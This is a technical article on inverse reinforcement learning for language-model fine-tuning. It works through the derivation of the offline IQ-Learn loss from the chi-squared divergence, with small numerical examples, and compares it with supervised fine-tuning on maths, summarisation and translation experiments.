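# Inverse reinforcement learning for fine-tuning language models: offline and online methods

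## Imitating text as a decision problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward from examples of expert behaviour. An IRL method searches for a reward function that scores the expert's examples highest, and trains a model to maximise that reward. The idea comes from robotics and control, where showing a machine what to do is often easier than writing a formula for success. Language models pose the same difficulty, because people regularly write helpful answers but nobody has a formula for one.

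Developers already make heavy use of such examples. They collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses to imitate, written by people or by a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts a pretrained language model to make the demonstrated text more probable. IRL is an attempt to learn more from the same demonstrations. Whether more can be learned depends partly on how text generation differs from robotics, and these differences become clear when text generation is described in the formal language of reinforcement learning.

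### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far; a sampler draws one token and appends it. This fits the standard formal model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and a reward. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_0, y_1, \dots$ for the tokens of the response. Then

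$$s_t = (x, y_0, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, y_t).$$

The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, which we call a "prefix". The action $a_t$ is the next token, and the transition appends it to the prefix. The language model is the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives each possible next token a probability. An end-of-sequence marker ends the response. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the process then enters an absorbing state and receives no further reward.

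This decision process is unusual by the standards of robotics. Its transitions are deterministic and known, and only one path leads to any given prefix. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) describe language modelling as moving down a tree whose nodes are partial texts.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as a decision process with no reward function, so one must be supplied from data. They also explain how answer length matters under the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300, but with a smaller $\gamma$, the shorter answer is worth more.

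Much work on reinforcement learning for language models treats the whole response as one action that earns one reward. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making such training stable, presents both the token-level and response-level versions, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the response-level version a bandit problem, the standard term for a decision with a single step. The response-level version is adequate if one only wants to score finished answers. But it has no intermediate prefixes, and much of the case for IRL concerns which prefixes a model generates, so we use the token-level version here.

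### Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and SFT minimises the negative of that sum, averaged over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

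*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What is the color of the sky?" and the answer "The color of the sky is blue". Training splits the answer into pairs, each made up of a context and the correct next token. After the question alone, the next token is "The"; after the question plus "The", it is "color"; and so on. Predicting the next token in each pair is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes.

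Roboticists call this procedure behaviour cloning. They record what an expert saw and did, then fit a model that predicts the action from the observation. ALVINN, an autonomous driving system from the late 1980s, learned to imitate human drivers this way. If prefixes are treated as observations and tokens as actions, the SFT loss is the same formula as the behaviour cloning loss.

Every prefix in the formula comes from the demonstrator. But in use, the model has to continue prefixes that it produced itself, and a mistake early in an answer can lead to more mistakes later.

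### Inferring a reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000): extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In symbols, given an expert policy $\pi_E$, find a reward $r(s,a)$ such that no policy $\pi$ beats the expert on it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

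This has far too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere is one, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore began by characterising the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tied the answer down with a probabilistic model. They assume that the expert is only approximately optimal and picks a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Among all the distributions that agree with the expert's observed behaviour, this is the one that commits to the least beyond it, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later refinement for environments with chance in them as the most popular form of IRL. Text has no such chance,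 so the simple version will do. If $R(x,y)$ is the total reward of response $y$, then

$$\pi_R(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp R(x,y')},$$

and one looks for the $R$ that makes the demonstrations most probable.

That is closer to SFT than it looks. For any language model $\pi$, setting $R(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$ makes the denominator 1, and the formula gives $\pi$. So every language model is the optimal policy when the reward is its own log-probability. If any reward is allowed, the most likely reward therefore gives the most likely model, which is the SFT solution. IRL can differ from SFT only if it restricts the reward, uses a different measure of distance from the expert, or uses text from outside the demonstrations.

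Readers who have met reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may wonder what is new here, since RLHF also goes from human data to a reward and from the reward to a policy. The human data are different. RLHF shows people two answers to one prompt and asks which is better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite draft reply with an explanation and a new deadline. The preference pair holds the same draft and, marked as worse, the advice to "just say you were busy". RLHF then fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ to

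$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w)\big)}.$$

IRL has no rejected answer $y_l$, so it must either learn its reward from good answers alone or treat the model's own output as the baseline to improve on.

In the 2024 paper, Sun and van der Schaar argue that demonstrations are nonetheless better training data, because preference labels are noisy and expensive, and private data may not be fit to show to outside annotators. The points about cost and privacy seem fair, but their claim that demonstrations "always" have higher quality and less noise is too strong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that SFT depends heavily on the quality of its demonstrations. IRL has no obvious way to avoid this problem, because it assumes the demonstrations are (nearly) optimal.

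### Matching what the expert does, and where

Most IRL methods for language models never solve Ng and Russell's problem directly. They compare two distributions instead. The discounted state distribution of a policy records how often it meets each prefix, and multiplying by the policy gives the state-action distribution, also called the occupancy measure:

$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi), \qquad \mu_\pi(s,a) = \rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

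For the expert, write $\rho_E$ and $\mu_E$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes everything sum to 1.

This object is useful because the expected discounted reward of a policy is just the average of $r(s,a)$ under $\mu_\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. Two policies with the same state-action distribution therefore earn the same under every reward there is, including the unknown one. Copy the expert's distribution and the expert's reward comes along with it. IRL methods turn this into a game between a reward and a policy:

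$$\min_\pi \max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[r(s,a)] - \psi(r).$$

Training adjusts the reward to separate the expert from the model, adjusts the policy to close the gap, and stops when no reward can separate them. The penalty $\psi$ keeps the reward from growing without limit. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) explain in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, building on a result of Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, that each suitable choice of $\psi$ amounts to a particular measure of distance between $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_E$.

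The usual measures are $f$-divergences. Pick a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and average it over the ratio of the two distributions:

$$D_f(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_E) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\!\left[ f\!\left( \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_E(s,a)} \right) \right].$$

This divergence is zero when the distributions agree and, if $f$ is strictly convex at 1, positive otherwise. Methods often also subtract a small multiple of the policy's entropy to reward varied output.

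The best-known case is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and here the literature has a naming problem. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a Google DeepMind paper and the most thorough test of IRL on language models against SFT, choose $f(t) = -\log t$ and call the result "reverse KL". Substituting that $f$ into the formula above gives

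$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\!\left[ \log \frac{\mu_E(s,a)}{\mu_\pi(s,a)} \right] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu_E \,\|\, \mu_\pi),$$

an average over the expert's behaviour, which nearly everyone else calls the *forward* KL. The likely source of the mix-up is that Ghasemipour and colleagues use the same $f$ with the two distributions in the opposite order, and there it really does produce the reverse KL. From here on, "forward" means $\mathrm{KL}(\text{expert} \,\|\, \text{model})$ and "reverse" means $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{expert})$.

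Each state-action distribution is a product, so the logarithm splits, and the forward KL splits with it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_E \,\|\, \mu_\pi) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi)}_{\text{prefixes visited}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]}_{\text{likelihood}}.$$

The likelihood term is the SFT loss with a discount on later tokens, plus a constant that does not depend on the model. The prefix term encourages the model to visit the same prefixes as the expert. Wulfmeier and colleagues interpret this as the difference between IRL and SFT, since both match the expert's actions but IRL also tries to match the states the expert visits. Robotics research provides good evidence that this addition matters. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared methods on simulated control tasks and concluded that matching the expert's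 states contributed most to IRL's advantage over behaviour cloning.

For text, however, the prefix term turns out to be more of the same. Only one path leads to a prefix, so the probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it, and the log of that product is again a sum of SFT terms. One can count how much weight each demonstrated token receives. The likelihood term gives token $y_i$ a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^i$. The prefix term counts $y_i$ once for every later prefix that contains it, which adds up to $\gamma^{i+1}$. Together,

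$$(1-\gamma)\gamma^i + \gamma^{i+1} = \gamma^i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mu_E \,\|\, \mu_\pi) = C - \mathbb{E}_{E}\sum_i \gamma^i \log \pi(y_i \mid s_i),$$

with $C$ a constant and $\mathbb{E}_E$ an average over prompts and expert responses. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first token gets 0.1 from the likelihood term and 0.9 from the prefix term, for a total of 1, while the eleventh token gets about 0.35 in all. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, what remains is the plain SFT loss. Cundy and Ermon prove the same reduction for models that can only append tokens, and Sun and van der Schaar's 2024 paper reaches the matching result for whole responses: minimising the forward KL between complete answers is SFT, exactly.

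Robots are different because many routes lead to the same position. The probability of being at a position is a sum over all routes to it, including those no expert took, and it can't be determined from demonstrations alone. Cundy and Ermon create a similar situation in text by giving the model a backspace action, which lets it reach the same sentence with or without a detour. Without such a mechanism, the argument that IRL beats SFT *because* it matches prefixes fails for the forward KL.

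The remaining option is to choose another divergence. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all the usual divergences are minimised when the model equals the expert. They differ in which errors they penalise most when a perfect match is out of reach. The forward KL is very large wherever the expert puts probability and the model puts almost none, so it drives the model to cover everything the expert might say, even if this puts some probability on things no expert would say. The reverse KL has the opposite tendency: it lets the model settle on one of the expert's habits and drop the rest. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue for the reverse KL on these grounds, after finding that behaviour cloning tends to blend an expert's distinct ways of doing a task into something in between. However, the reverse KL averages over the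 model's own text and requires the expert's probability for that text, which is unknown. Adversarial methods therefore estimate the ratio between the expert's and the model's probabilities with a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell demonstrations from the model's output.

### Offline and online

*Offline* IRL computes its loss only on prefixes of the fixed demonstrations, while *online* IRL also uses prefixes of fresh rollouts, which are responses sampled from the model during training. Neither involves new human data, which confuses people because "online" in RLHF can mean collecting more labels from annotators. Sun and van der Schaar explicitly base the distinction on access to the transition rule. With text, everyone has this access because the rule just appends a token. A robotics team may have to work offline because it has no simulator, but a language-model team does so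 by choice, usually because sampling token by token is slow.

Suppose the prompt is "What colour is the sky?" and the demonstration is "The sky is blue". Partway through training, the model might produce the rollout "The sky seems green", which first differs from the demonstration at the third token.

| Prefix after the prompt | Next token | Where it occurs | SFT | Offline IRL | Online IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
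| (nothing) | The | both | yes | yes | yes |
| The | sky | both | yes | yes | yes |
| The sky | is | demonstration | yes | yes | yes |
| The sky is | blue | demonstration | yes | yes | yes |
| The sky is blue | (end) | demonstration | yes | yes | yes |
| The sky | seems | rollout | no | no | yes |
| The sky seems | green | rollout | no | no | yes |
| The sky seems green | (end) | rollout | no | no | yes |

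SFT and offline IRL train on the same five tokens but with different losses. SFT treats predicting "is" only as a classification problem. Offline inverse soft Q-learning, the main offline method, also ties the log-probability of "is" to the change in estimated value between "The sky" and "The sky is", so later tokens in the demonstration affect the training of earlier ones.

SFT lowers the probability of "seems" indirectly, by raising that of "is", because the probabilities after "The sky" must sum to 1. But suppose the model still gives "The" a probability of 0.8, "sky" 0.9 and "seems" 0.1. Then 7.2% of its answers will begin with "The sky seems", and neither SFT nor offline IRL has a training example of how to continue from there. Continuing with "blue" would still make a correct sentence. Online IRL does train at that prefix, and its learned reward can give "green" a lower score. Still,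 no demonstration contains the prefix, so any preference for "blue" has to come from the reward generalising from "The sky is blue".

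## Offline inverse reinforcement learning: the inverse soft Q-learning loss

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) introduced inverse soft Q-learning for robotics and games. Many earlier methods trained a reward and a policy against each other, which is often unstable. IQ-Learn trains a single function that determines both. Given one demonstration and no access to the simulator, it reached expert performance on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum.

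For language models, Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrote the IQ-Learn loss in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(v,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\Big[\lambda\,\big(v(s) + \log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2 \;-\; \log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

Here $s'$ is the prefix $s$ with the token $a$ appended, and $v(s)$ is the value of the prefix $s$, which the model computes alongside its token probabilities. The last term is the SFT loss. The squared term, called the temporal-difference penalty, links token probabilities to values as in the earlier sky example. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the SFT loss remains.

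It is not obvious how this loss follows from IRL, because the loss lacks the explicit reward and the average over the model's own text that appeared in the previous section's game.

### From a game to a loss

The derivation needs a divergence other than the forward KL, because that one leads back to SFT. Garg and colleagues mainly use the chi-squared divergence, which is the $f$-divergence with $f(t) = (t-1)^2$. They compared several divergences on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with one demonstration and ten random seeds. Chi-squared, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger performed about equally well, and KL did worse. With an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$, the goal is

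$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_E(s,a)} - 1\Big)^2\right] - \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\log \pi(a\mid s)].$$

Nobody can compute this directly, since the expert's probabilities are unknown. The way around it is to rewrite $f$. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines, so $f(t) = \max_u\,[ut - f^*(u)]$, where $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. For $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ the maximum lies at $u = 2(t-1)$, which gives $f^*(u) = u + u^2/4$. Choosing a separate $u$ for every prefix and token, and writing $u = -r(s,a)$, turns the divergence into

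$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[r - \tfrac14 r^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[r].$$

The ratio has disappeared, leaving two averages that we can estimate from samples. This is the game between reward and policy from the previous section, with the penalty $\psi(r) = \tfrac14\mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}[r^2]$ on large rewards. The maximising reward is $r = 2(1 - \mu_\pi/\mu_E)$. It is positive where the model does something less often than the expert, negative where the model does it more often, and zero where the frequencies are equal.

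Adding the entropy bonus back gives

$$\min_\pi \max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[r - \tfrac14 r^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[r - \beta\log\pi\big].$$

In this order, the reward responds to each policy, which is how adversarial training works. But the objective is convex in the policy's state-action distribution and concave in the reward. Garg and colleagues, building on earlier work by Ho and Ermon, show that such a game has a unique saddle point, so the min and the max can change places:

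$$\max_r \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[r - \tfrac14 r^2\big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[r - \beta\log\pi\big] \Big\}.$$

Now the policy responds to each reward, and this is useful because the best response has a known formula. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Let $V(s)$ be the most that any policy can collect from prefix $s$ onwards, counting reward and entropy, and let $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$ be the same quantity when the next token is fixed to $a$. At each prefix, the policy has to maximise $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,[Q(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a\mid s)]$ with probabilities that sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, does in a few lines, gives

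$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Take the logarithm of the policy and substitute the definition of $Q$. The result is the soft-optimality identity:

$$r(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) = V(s) - \gamma V(s').$$

The equation holds for every token at every prefix, including tokens that the policy almost never picks. The game averages the left side over the model's own text, so we can replace that average with the average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$.

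That average doesn't depend on the text. Take any response with prefixes $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, where $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_T$ is the state after the end marker, which has value zero. Then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(V(s_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big) = V(s_0) - \gamma^T V(s_T) = V(s_0),$$

because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. "The sky is blue" and "The sky seems green" pass through different prefixes, but both sums come to the value of the prompt "What colour is the sky?". Averaging over prompts gives

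$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big].$$

So demonstrations can stand in for rollouts in this one term, provided that both start from the same prompts. This is the step that makes the method offline. Substituting it into the game, and then using the soft-optimality identity once more, leaves

$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\Big[r - \tfrac14 r^2 - \big(r - \beta\log\pi\big)\Big] = \max_r \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\big[\beta\log\pi - \tfrac14 r^2\big].$$

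The linear reward terms cancel. What remains is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus the penalty on large rewards.

Training still seems to require a search over rewards, with a reinforcement-learning problem to solve for each one to find its $\pi$. A change of variables avoids this. Garg and colleagues prove that each reward corresponds to exactly one optimal $Q$, so one can search over $Q$ and compute the reward afterwards. And $Q$ contains the same information as $V$ and $\pi$ together, since $Q = V + \beta\log\pi$. Rescaling the value to $v = V/\beta$ turns the soft-optimality identity into a formula for the reward:

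$$r(s,a) = \beta\,\big(v(s) + \log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big).$$

Substituting this into the objective, dividing by $\beta$ and flipping the sign gives a loss whose squared term has weight $\beta/4$. Renaming $\beta/4$ as $\lambda$ gives the formula at the start of this section. The quantity inside the square is therefore the implicit reward, up to a constant factor. Although the method should reward demonstrated tokens, the penalty pulls their reward towards zero. The likelihood term now pushes in the other direction.

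The derivation that Wulfmeier and colleagues print contains some errors. They give the chi-squared conjugate as $t - t^2/4$, with the wrong sign on the square. This sign would make the penalty negative, and the model could lower its loss without limit by making the squared term larger. They also print $\lambda$ instead of the discount $\gamma$ in the soft-optimality identity, the telescoping identity and the change of variables, and they omit the factor $1-\gamma$ from the telescoping identity. Their final loss has the correct signs and discount. It absorbs the factor of 1/4 into $\lambda$, so their $\lambda$ is the entropy weight at the start of the derivation and a quarter of that weight at the end.

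The loss itself is older than its use on language models. Garg and colleagues give the offline case as

$$\min_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_E}\Big[-\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big) + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ scales the divergence and the entropy weight is 1. Since $Q - V = \log\pi$ in these units, this is the same loss with $\lambda = 1/(4\alpha)$. They also point out that it matches the objective of CQL, a method for reinforcement learning on fixed data, with every reward set to zero. Wulfmeier and colleagues contributed the reading of it as SFT plus a penalty whose weight a developer can turn down to nothing.

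Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that IQ-Learn has the same solutions as SFT when the reward has no regulariser ($\lambda = 0$) and $\gamma = 1$. They take this to mean that SFT is itself a form of IRL. The equivalence is correct, but it is another case of an unrestricted reward leading back to SFT. The condition $\gamma = 1$ matters because a smaller $\gamma$ gives later tokens less weight, unless the implementation weights all tokens equally.

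### Reading values from logits

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary an unnormalised score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. This is the formula for the optimal policy above, with logits in place of $Q/\beta$. IQ-Learn can therefore start from an ordinary pretrained model, declare its logits $\ell(s,a)$ to be Q-values, and continue training:

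$$v(s) = \log\sum_a \exp \ell(s,a), \qquad \log\pi(a\mid s) = \ell(s,a) - v(s).$$

Cundy and Ermon had already trained language-model logits as Q-values, though their loss also needs samples from the model. The offline version needs no reward network, no value network and no sampling. Adding the two formulas together also simplifies the penalty, because $v(s) + \log\pi(a\mid s)$ is just the logit of the demonstrated token:

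$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\,\big(\ell(s,a) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2.$$

The penalty compares the raw logit of each demonstrated token with the log-sum-exp of the logits one step later. A single pass over the demonstration computes both.

Kang shows that when an action can lead to different next states, as in robotics, squaring a temporal-difference error computed from one sampled next state gives a biased estimate. The bias comes from the variance of the next state's value, so training would favour values that vary little between possible outcomes, whether or not those values are accurate. In text generation, the bias is zero because appending a token can lead to only one next state.

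Pretraining does not determine $v(s)$, because adding the same constant to every logit at a prefix raises $v(s)$ by that constant without changing the probabilities. Wulfmeier and colleagues call this constant a state-based offset and note that it can make the initial values arbitrarily inaccurate. They considered stabilising training with an extra KL term or by computing values separately from the relative scores of tokens, but found neither necessary.

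The value of the state after the end marker is fixed at zero, which gives the offsets a reference point. Suppose every logit at every prefix is too high by the same amount $c$. With $\gamma = 1$, the error cancels between successive prefixes and remains only at the end marker, where the next value is fixed at zero. With $\gamma < 1$, an error of $(1-\gamma)c$ also remains at every earlier token. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried learning the terminal value instead, as other work had done, and saw no improvement.

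They begin training with a short warm-up on SFT alone, which only requires setting $\lambda = 0$. The warm-up brings the policy closer to the demonstrations but doesn't reliably correct the offsets. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the logits at a prefix sums to zero, so SFT moves all of these logits up or down together only as a side effect of changing shared weights.

### One token, worked through

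Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the logits at a prefix are $(2, 1, 0)$. The demonstration continues with the first token, the next prefix has value 1.5, $\gamma = 1$, and $\lambda = 0.1$.

The value of the prefix is $\log(e^2 + e^1 + e^0) = 2.408$. The demonstrated token has log-probability $2 - 2.408 = -0.408$, which is a probability of about 0.665. The temporal-difference error is $2.408 - 0.408 - 1.5 = 0.5$. The loss is therefore

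$$0.408 + 0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.408 + 0.025 = 0.433.$$

Adding 1 to all three logits leaves the probabilities and the SFT term unchanged. But the value rises to 3.408, the error rises to 1.5, and the penalty becomes $0.1 \times 1.5^2 = 0.225$, nine times as large as before. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the original logits instead would make the penalty zero, also without changing the probabilities.

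| Logits | Probability of demonstrated token | SFT term | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.665 | 0.408 | 0 | 0.408 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.408 | 0.025 | 0.433 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 0.665 | 0.408 | 0.225 | 0.633 |

The offset also affects what the model learns from this token. SFT has a gradient of $0.665 - 1 = -0.335$ on the demonstrated logit, so a training step raises that logit. The penalty contributes $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ in the opposite direction with logits $(2,1,0)$, and 0.3 with $(3,2,1)$, which nearly cancels the SFT gradient. Training can also reduce the error in other ways, such as raising the value of the next prefix, but a badly wrong offset can interfere with imitation until training corrects it.

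### What the penalty can and cannot do

The worked example shows that a shift in the logits can remove the penalty without changing any probability, which raises the question of whether the model can learn anything from the penalty. The argument below follows from the formula and is not a published experimental finding.

Suppose that every prefix in the data has exactly one demonstrated continuation, and that the model can set the offset at each prefix independently. Start at the end of a demonstration, where the value is zero, and work backwards, choosing each value so that the temporal-difference error vanishes:

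$$v(s_t) = \gamma v(s_{t+1}) - \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

This has a solution for every policy. The table shows a solution for "The sky is blue" with $\gamma = 1$ and made-up probabilities.

| Prefix after the prompt | Next token | Probability | Value that removes the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.80 | 1.58 |
| The | sky | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| The sky | is | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| The sky is | blue | 0.60 | 0.56 |
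| The sky is blue | (end) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each value is the negative log-probability of the rest of the demonstration. The penalty can also be made zero for a poor model that gives each of these five tokens a probability of 0.01, with values falling from 23.03 at the prompt to 4.61 before the end marker. Since the penalty can be made zero for any policy, minimising the whole loss gives the same policy as minimising the SFT term alone.

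This freedom arises because the regulariser $\psi$ averages $r^2$ over demonstrated tokens only. The rewards of all other tokens are unconstrained, so they can take whatever values the chosen offsets require.

The conditions are not exotic. If every prompt in a dataset is different and has one response, then every prefix within the responses has a single demonstrated continuation. The condition that fails in practice is the independence of the offsets, because a neural network computes all of its logits with the same weights. Any gain over SFT at the minimum of the loss must therefore come from these shared weights or from data in which prefixes branch. (Training that stops before the minimum can also end up somewhere different, because the penalty changes the gradients along the way.)

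Branching is easier to analyse. Suppose experts answer a yes/no question with a single token, after which the response ends, and 75% of them choose "yes". Both answers lead to a terminal value of zero, so the prefix would need a value of $-\log\pi(\text{yes})$ to remove one error and $-\log\pi(\text{no})$ to remove the other. One number can't do both unless the two answers have equal probability. With the best choice of value, the penalty comes to

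$$\lambda \times 0.75 \times 0.25 \times \Big(\log\frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{no})}\Big)^2.$$

SFT would settle on 75% for "yes". With $\lambda = 0.1$, the full loss has its minimum at about 71.5%. The original objective, the chi-squared divergence minus $\beta$ times the entropy, is also smallest at about 71.5% when $\beta = 4\lambda = 0.4$, so the derivation passes this check. The penalty evens out the probabilities of the demonstrated alternatives, which moves the model slightly away from the expert's frequencies and makes its outputs more varied.

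With longer responses and $\gamma = 1$, the penalty at a fork is zero only if the model gives the complete continuations on both sides the same total log-probability. Robotics has many more constraints of this kind, since all routes to a position must share a single value. This may partly explain why IQ-Learn did so well on control tasks, and it is a reason not to expect equally large gains on text.

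The choice of divergence also matters less than the derivation suggests. The point of replacing the forward KL was to change which errors a limited model makes. However, Garg and colleagues' proofs assume that the reward and $Q$ can be any functions, and the loss is no longer equivalent to the divergence when the model is limited. When $\beta = 0$, for example, the original objective is the pure chi-squared divergence, but the final loss is SFT, which minimises the forward KL. For small $\lambda$, a limited model should therefore make roughly the same errors as under SFT.

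The penalty's effect is harder to analyse with shared weights, but two extreme cases are simple. If the network could choose every offset freely, the penalty would have no effect at the minimum, as above. At the other extreme, $v$ would be fixed at zero everywhere, and with $\gamma = 1$ the penalty would reduce to $\lambda(\log\pi(a\mid s))^2$. This would multiply the SFT gradient for each demonstrated token by $1 + 2\lambda\,|\log\pi(a\mid s)|$, giving more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gradient would be 1.92 times as large as under SFT for a token with probability 0.01, but only 1.02 times as large for a token with probability 0.9.

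A real network lies somewhere in between. It can learn that a prefix near the end of an answer usually has little surprise left and should have a low value. But it can't predict from the prefix alone which of several reasonable continuations a demonstration will take. If two prompts are worded almost identically and one demonstration answers "blue" while the other answers "grey", the network will give both prompts similar logits and values. The penalty then evens out the probabilities of the two demonstrations much as it would for branches from a single prefix.

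## How offline inverse RL compares with supervised fine-tuning in experiments

The offline IQ-Learn loss gives reason to expect somewhat more varied answers than SFT produces, but less reason to expect higher scores. Wulfmeier and colleagues ran the main experiments that test both expectations. They fine-tuned Google's T5 at three sizes, from about 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and Gecko, a model in Google's PaLM2 family. They updated all the weights, whereas Cundy and Ermon had trained only small add-on modules, so quirks of such modules can't affect the comparison.

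Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models to solve school maths problems (GSM8K) and to summarise news articles in one sentence (XSUM). They ran each T5 experiment with three random seeds and several penalty weights $\lambda$. They fine-tuned a PaLM2 model to solve GSM8K problems, summarise online posts (TLDR) and translate English into German (WMT22). To save computation, they used a single $\lambda$ per task in the main PaLM2 experiments and varied the sampling temperature instead.

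The maths score is the percentage of correct answers. The summarisation and translation scores, ROUGE and BLEU, measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. To measure diversity, Wulfmeier and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which compares each output with the model's other outputs instead of a reference text. A lower Self-BLEU means more diverse outputs.

Self-BLEU compares only wording. It scores two maths solutions as almost identical if they follow the same template but end in 12 and 15, and it scores two paraphrases of the same wrong solution as different. Wulfmeier and colleagues don't state whether they compare answers to the same prompt, the comparison that matters to someone who samples several answers and keeps the best. They acknowledge that such measures can't show whether the diversity helps later training.

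### Scores, diversity and temperature

On T5, IQ-Learn scored slightly higher than SFT on both tasks, more clearly on GSM8K. The gain in diversity was larger. The paper plots these results without giving exact values. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that IRL makes better use of the structure that maths solutions share, but they did not test this. Larger models scored higher but produced more similar outputs, so the trade-off between score and diversity matters more for them.

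Diversity alone is easy to get by raising the sampling temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the sampler computes probabilities. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and temperatures near 0 make the sampler pick the most probable token almost every time. In the earlier yes/no example, IQ-Learn lowered the probability of "yes" from SFT's 75% to 71.5%. Sampling the SFT model at a temperature of about 1.2 gives the same probability with no change to training.

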